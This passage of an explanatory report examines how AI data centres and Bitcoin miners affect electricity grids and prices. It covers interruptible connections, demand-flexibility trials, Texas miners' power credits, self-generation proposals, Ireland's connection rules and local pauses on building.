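PJM had also planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 megawatts of new supply. In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large customers, and by early November analysts thought PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). If PJM had signed contracts for the full amount a few weeks earlier, someone could have had to pay for more than 6,000 megawatts that were no longer expected to be needed.

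### Faster access in return for cutting demand

Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of the grid has spare capacity the rest of the time. A site can start sooner if it accepts an interruptible, or non-firm, connection, under which it agrees to use less power when supply is short.

Suppose an area's grid can carry 10 gigawatts, and demand exceeds 9.5 gigawatts for only 50 hours a year. A new 500-megawatt data centre would overload the grid in those hours. If the data centre switches off for all 50 hours, it can connect without new lines and still run for 99.4% of the year.

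In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer interim non-firm service to sites built beside power plants, so that they can start before the grid upgrades they need are complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. FERC has since approved a non-firm service for large customers of the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. The IEA favours such connections because they can delay or avoid expensive construction.

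In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that American grids could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. With a 1% cut, the figure rose to 126 gigawatts. The study compared demand with the peaks that each region already plans for, but did not check whether particular lines could carry the power, so the spare capacity may not be where developers want to build.

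### Can AI sites really cut their demand?

A company can cut a data centre's power use by pausing the training of a model and resuming later from a saved copy, or by sending users' requests to a data centre in another region. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, Arizona, software from the company Emerald AI slowed or paused jobs that could wait, which cut the power used by a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the work within agreed limits on delay. This is good evidence that the method works, but the trial used a small cluster running chosen jobs, which is very different from a gigawatt site serving paying customers, and Emerald AI sells the software.

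Money is a bigger obstacle to flexible power use than engineering. At Couch's rate of 75 watt-hours per dollar, an AI company earns about $13,000 from each megawatt-hour. Texas caps the ordinary wholesale price of power at $5,000 per megawatt-hour, so a company serving users would normally lose money by switching off, even in a severe shortage. If the work can wait a few hours, the company may earn the same amount later. An AI company has a much stronger reason to be flexible if it can open its site a year earlier in return.

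The operator can also use batteries or generators to keep its chips running while taking less from the grid. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Batteries can cover a shortage of a few hours without local pollution, but a cold spell lasting several days would require generators or cuts in computing.

### Payments to Bitcoin miners in Texas

Bitcoin miners can stop within seconds and lose only the coins they would have earned. In early December 2026, an efficient machine earned about $59 per megawatt-hour, so its owner gained by switching off whenever power was worth more than that. Miners in Texas can benefit from switching off in three ways.

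Some cryptocurrency miners buy power years ahead at a fixed price and sell it back when the market price rises. A 100-megawatt mine that has bought power at $30 per megawatt-hour would earn $5,900 from an hour of mining. If the market price is $2,000 per megawatt-hour, it can earn $200,000 by switching off and selling the power. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also pays miners to be ready to cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Miners can also avoid transmission charges by switching off during four peak periods, one in each month from June to September, because Texas bases the charges on each large customer's demand in those periods.

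The bitcoin mining company Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, of which $24.2 million came from selling power back and $7.4 million from ERCOT's programmes for reducing demand. The credits were worth more than three times as much as the 333 bitcoin it mined that month, which were worth roughly $9 million.

Critics argue that other customers are paying miners to remove demand that the miners added. In a 2023 simulation for *The New York Times*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that mining raised Texans' electricity costs by nearly 5%, or $1.8 billion a year. Miners reply that anyone who had bought the same power in advance could have sold it at the same price. They also point to the heatwave of July 2022, when miners switched off machines that used more than 1,000 megawatts, according to the Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group.

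A miner that sells back power it bought in advance isn't receiving a subsidy, since it would have lost money if prices had fallen. ERCOT also has to pay somebody to stand ready, and a miner may do it more cheaply than a power plant. But miners can't claim to have added supply, because switching off a mine only returns the grid to where it would have been without it.

The transmission charges are harder to defend. At an illustrative $70 per kilowatt a year, a 100-megawatt factory that runs through all four peaks pays $7 million, while a mine that shuts down during them pays nothing. The mine should pay less than the factory because it doesn't add to the peak. But it uses the same lines for thousands of other hours, and other customers have to cover its share. Senate Bill 6 requires the commission to review this method and amend its rules by the end of 2026. The outcome matters beyond mining,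 since large flexible customers, including data centres, could use 10% of the electricity on the main Texas grid in 2025, according to a federal estimate reported by the Congressional Research Service.

### Bringing their own power

The proposed Preventing Rate Inflation in Consumer Energy (PRICE) Act would instead require data centres above a certain size to generate all the electricity they use. Like the disclosure bills, it will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power supply and grid upgrades their data centres need, but the pledge doesn't bind state regulators and households can't enforce it.

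A site that relies entirely on its own gas plant needs spare machines for breakdowns, maintenance and sudden swings in demand. The IEA found that developers must build 30% to 70% more capacity than their demand, so a 500-megawatt data centre would need 650 to 850 megawatts of generators. Power plants on a shared grid rarely fail at the same time, so each customer needs less spare capacity. A rule that made every site self-sufficient would therefore protect other customers' bills but waste equipment. Gas turbines are scarce, and worldwide orders for them rose by 70% in 2025.

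On-site generation also brings the plant's pollution to the neighbourhood, as at Southaven. It would be better to let the data centre pay for a new plant anywhere on the same grid, as long as the lines could deliver its power. Everyone on the grid would then share the plant's spare capacity. Several grid operators included such rules in their November proposals to FERC. FERC had rejected PJM's earlier version in October, along with other parts of its plan. According to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), that decision left the issue largely to the states.

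### Ireland's conditions

Ireland has limited data centres' connections to the grid more than most countries have. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to judge each data centre by its location, its ability to generate its own power and its operator's willingness to cut demand. The national grid operator then indicated that it would not connect more data centres around Dublin before 2028.

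The regulator replaced this policy in December 2025. New data centres can connect again if they provide generators or batteries on site or nearby that match their demand, and offer that power to the wholesale market. Within six years, they must also meet 80% of their yearly demand with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

This avoids much of the waste of isolated on-site power, because the rest of the country can use the generators when the data centre doesn't need them. The renewable rule also adds clean supply instead of just trading certificates. A data centre that used 500 gigawatt-hours a year would need 400 from new renewable sources, or about 150 megawatts of wind turbines running at 30% of capacity. But the rule matches renewable supply to demand only over a year, and any gas burned when the wind drops would count against Ireland's carbon budget.

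### Pauses on building in the United States

Most American pauses on new data centres are local. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year after residents opposed a large project. Many other towns and counties have passed similar measures, usually to allow time to write rules on noise, water and land use.

Statewide pauses have been much harder to pass. Lawmakers in states including New York and Georgia proposed them in early 2026. In April Maine's legislature approved a pause until November 2027 for sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

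A pause can prevent a utility from building equipment for projects that are never built, but it delays both serious and speculative developers. AEP Ohio's pause lasted more than two years, and the utility learned which developers were serious only when it asked them for money. A local ban also gives residents little protection from regional costs. If a town in the PJM region turns away a data centre and the developer builds it elsewhere in the region, the town's residents still pay the higher capacity price.
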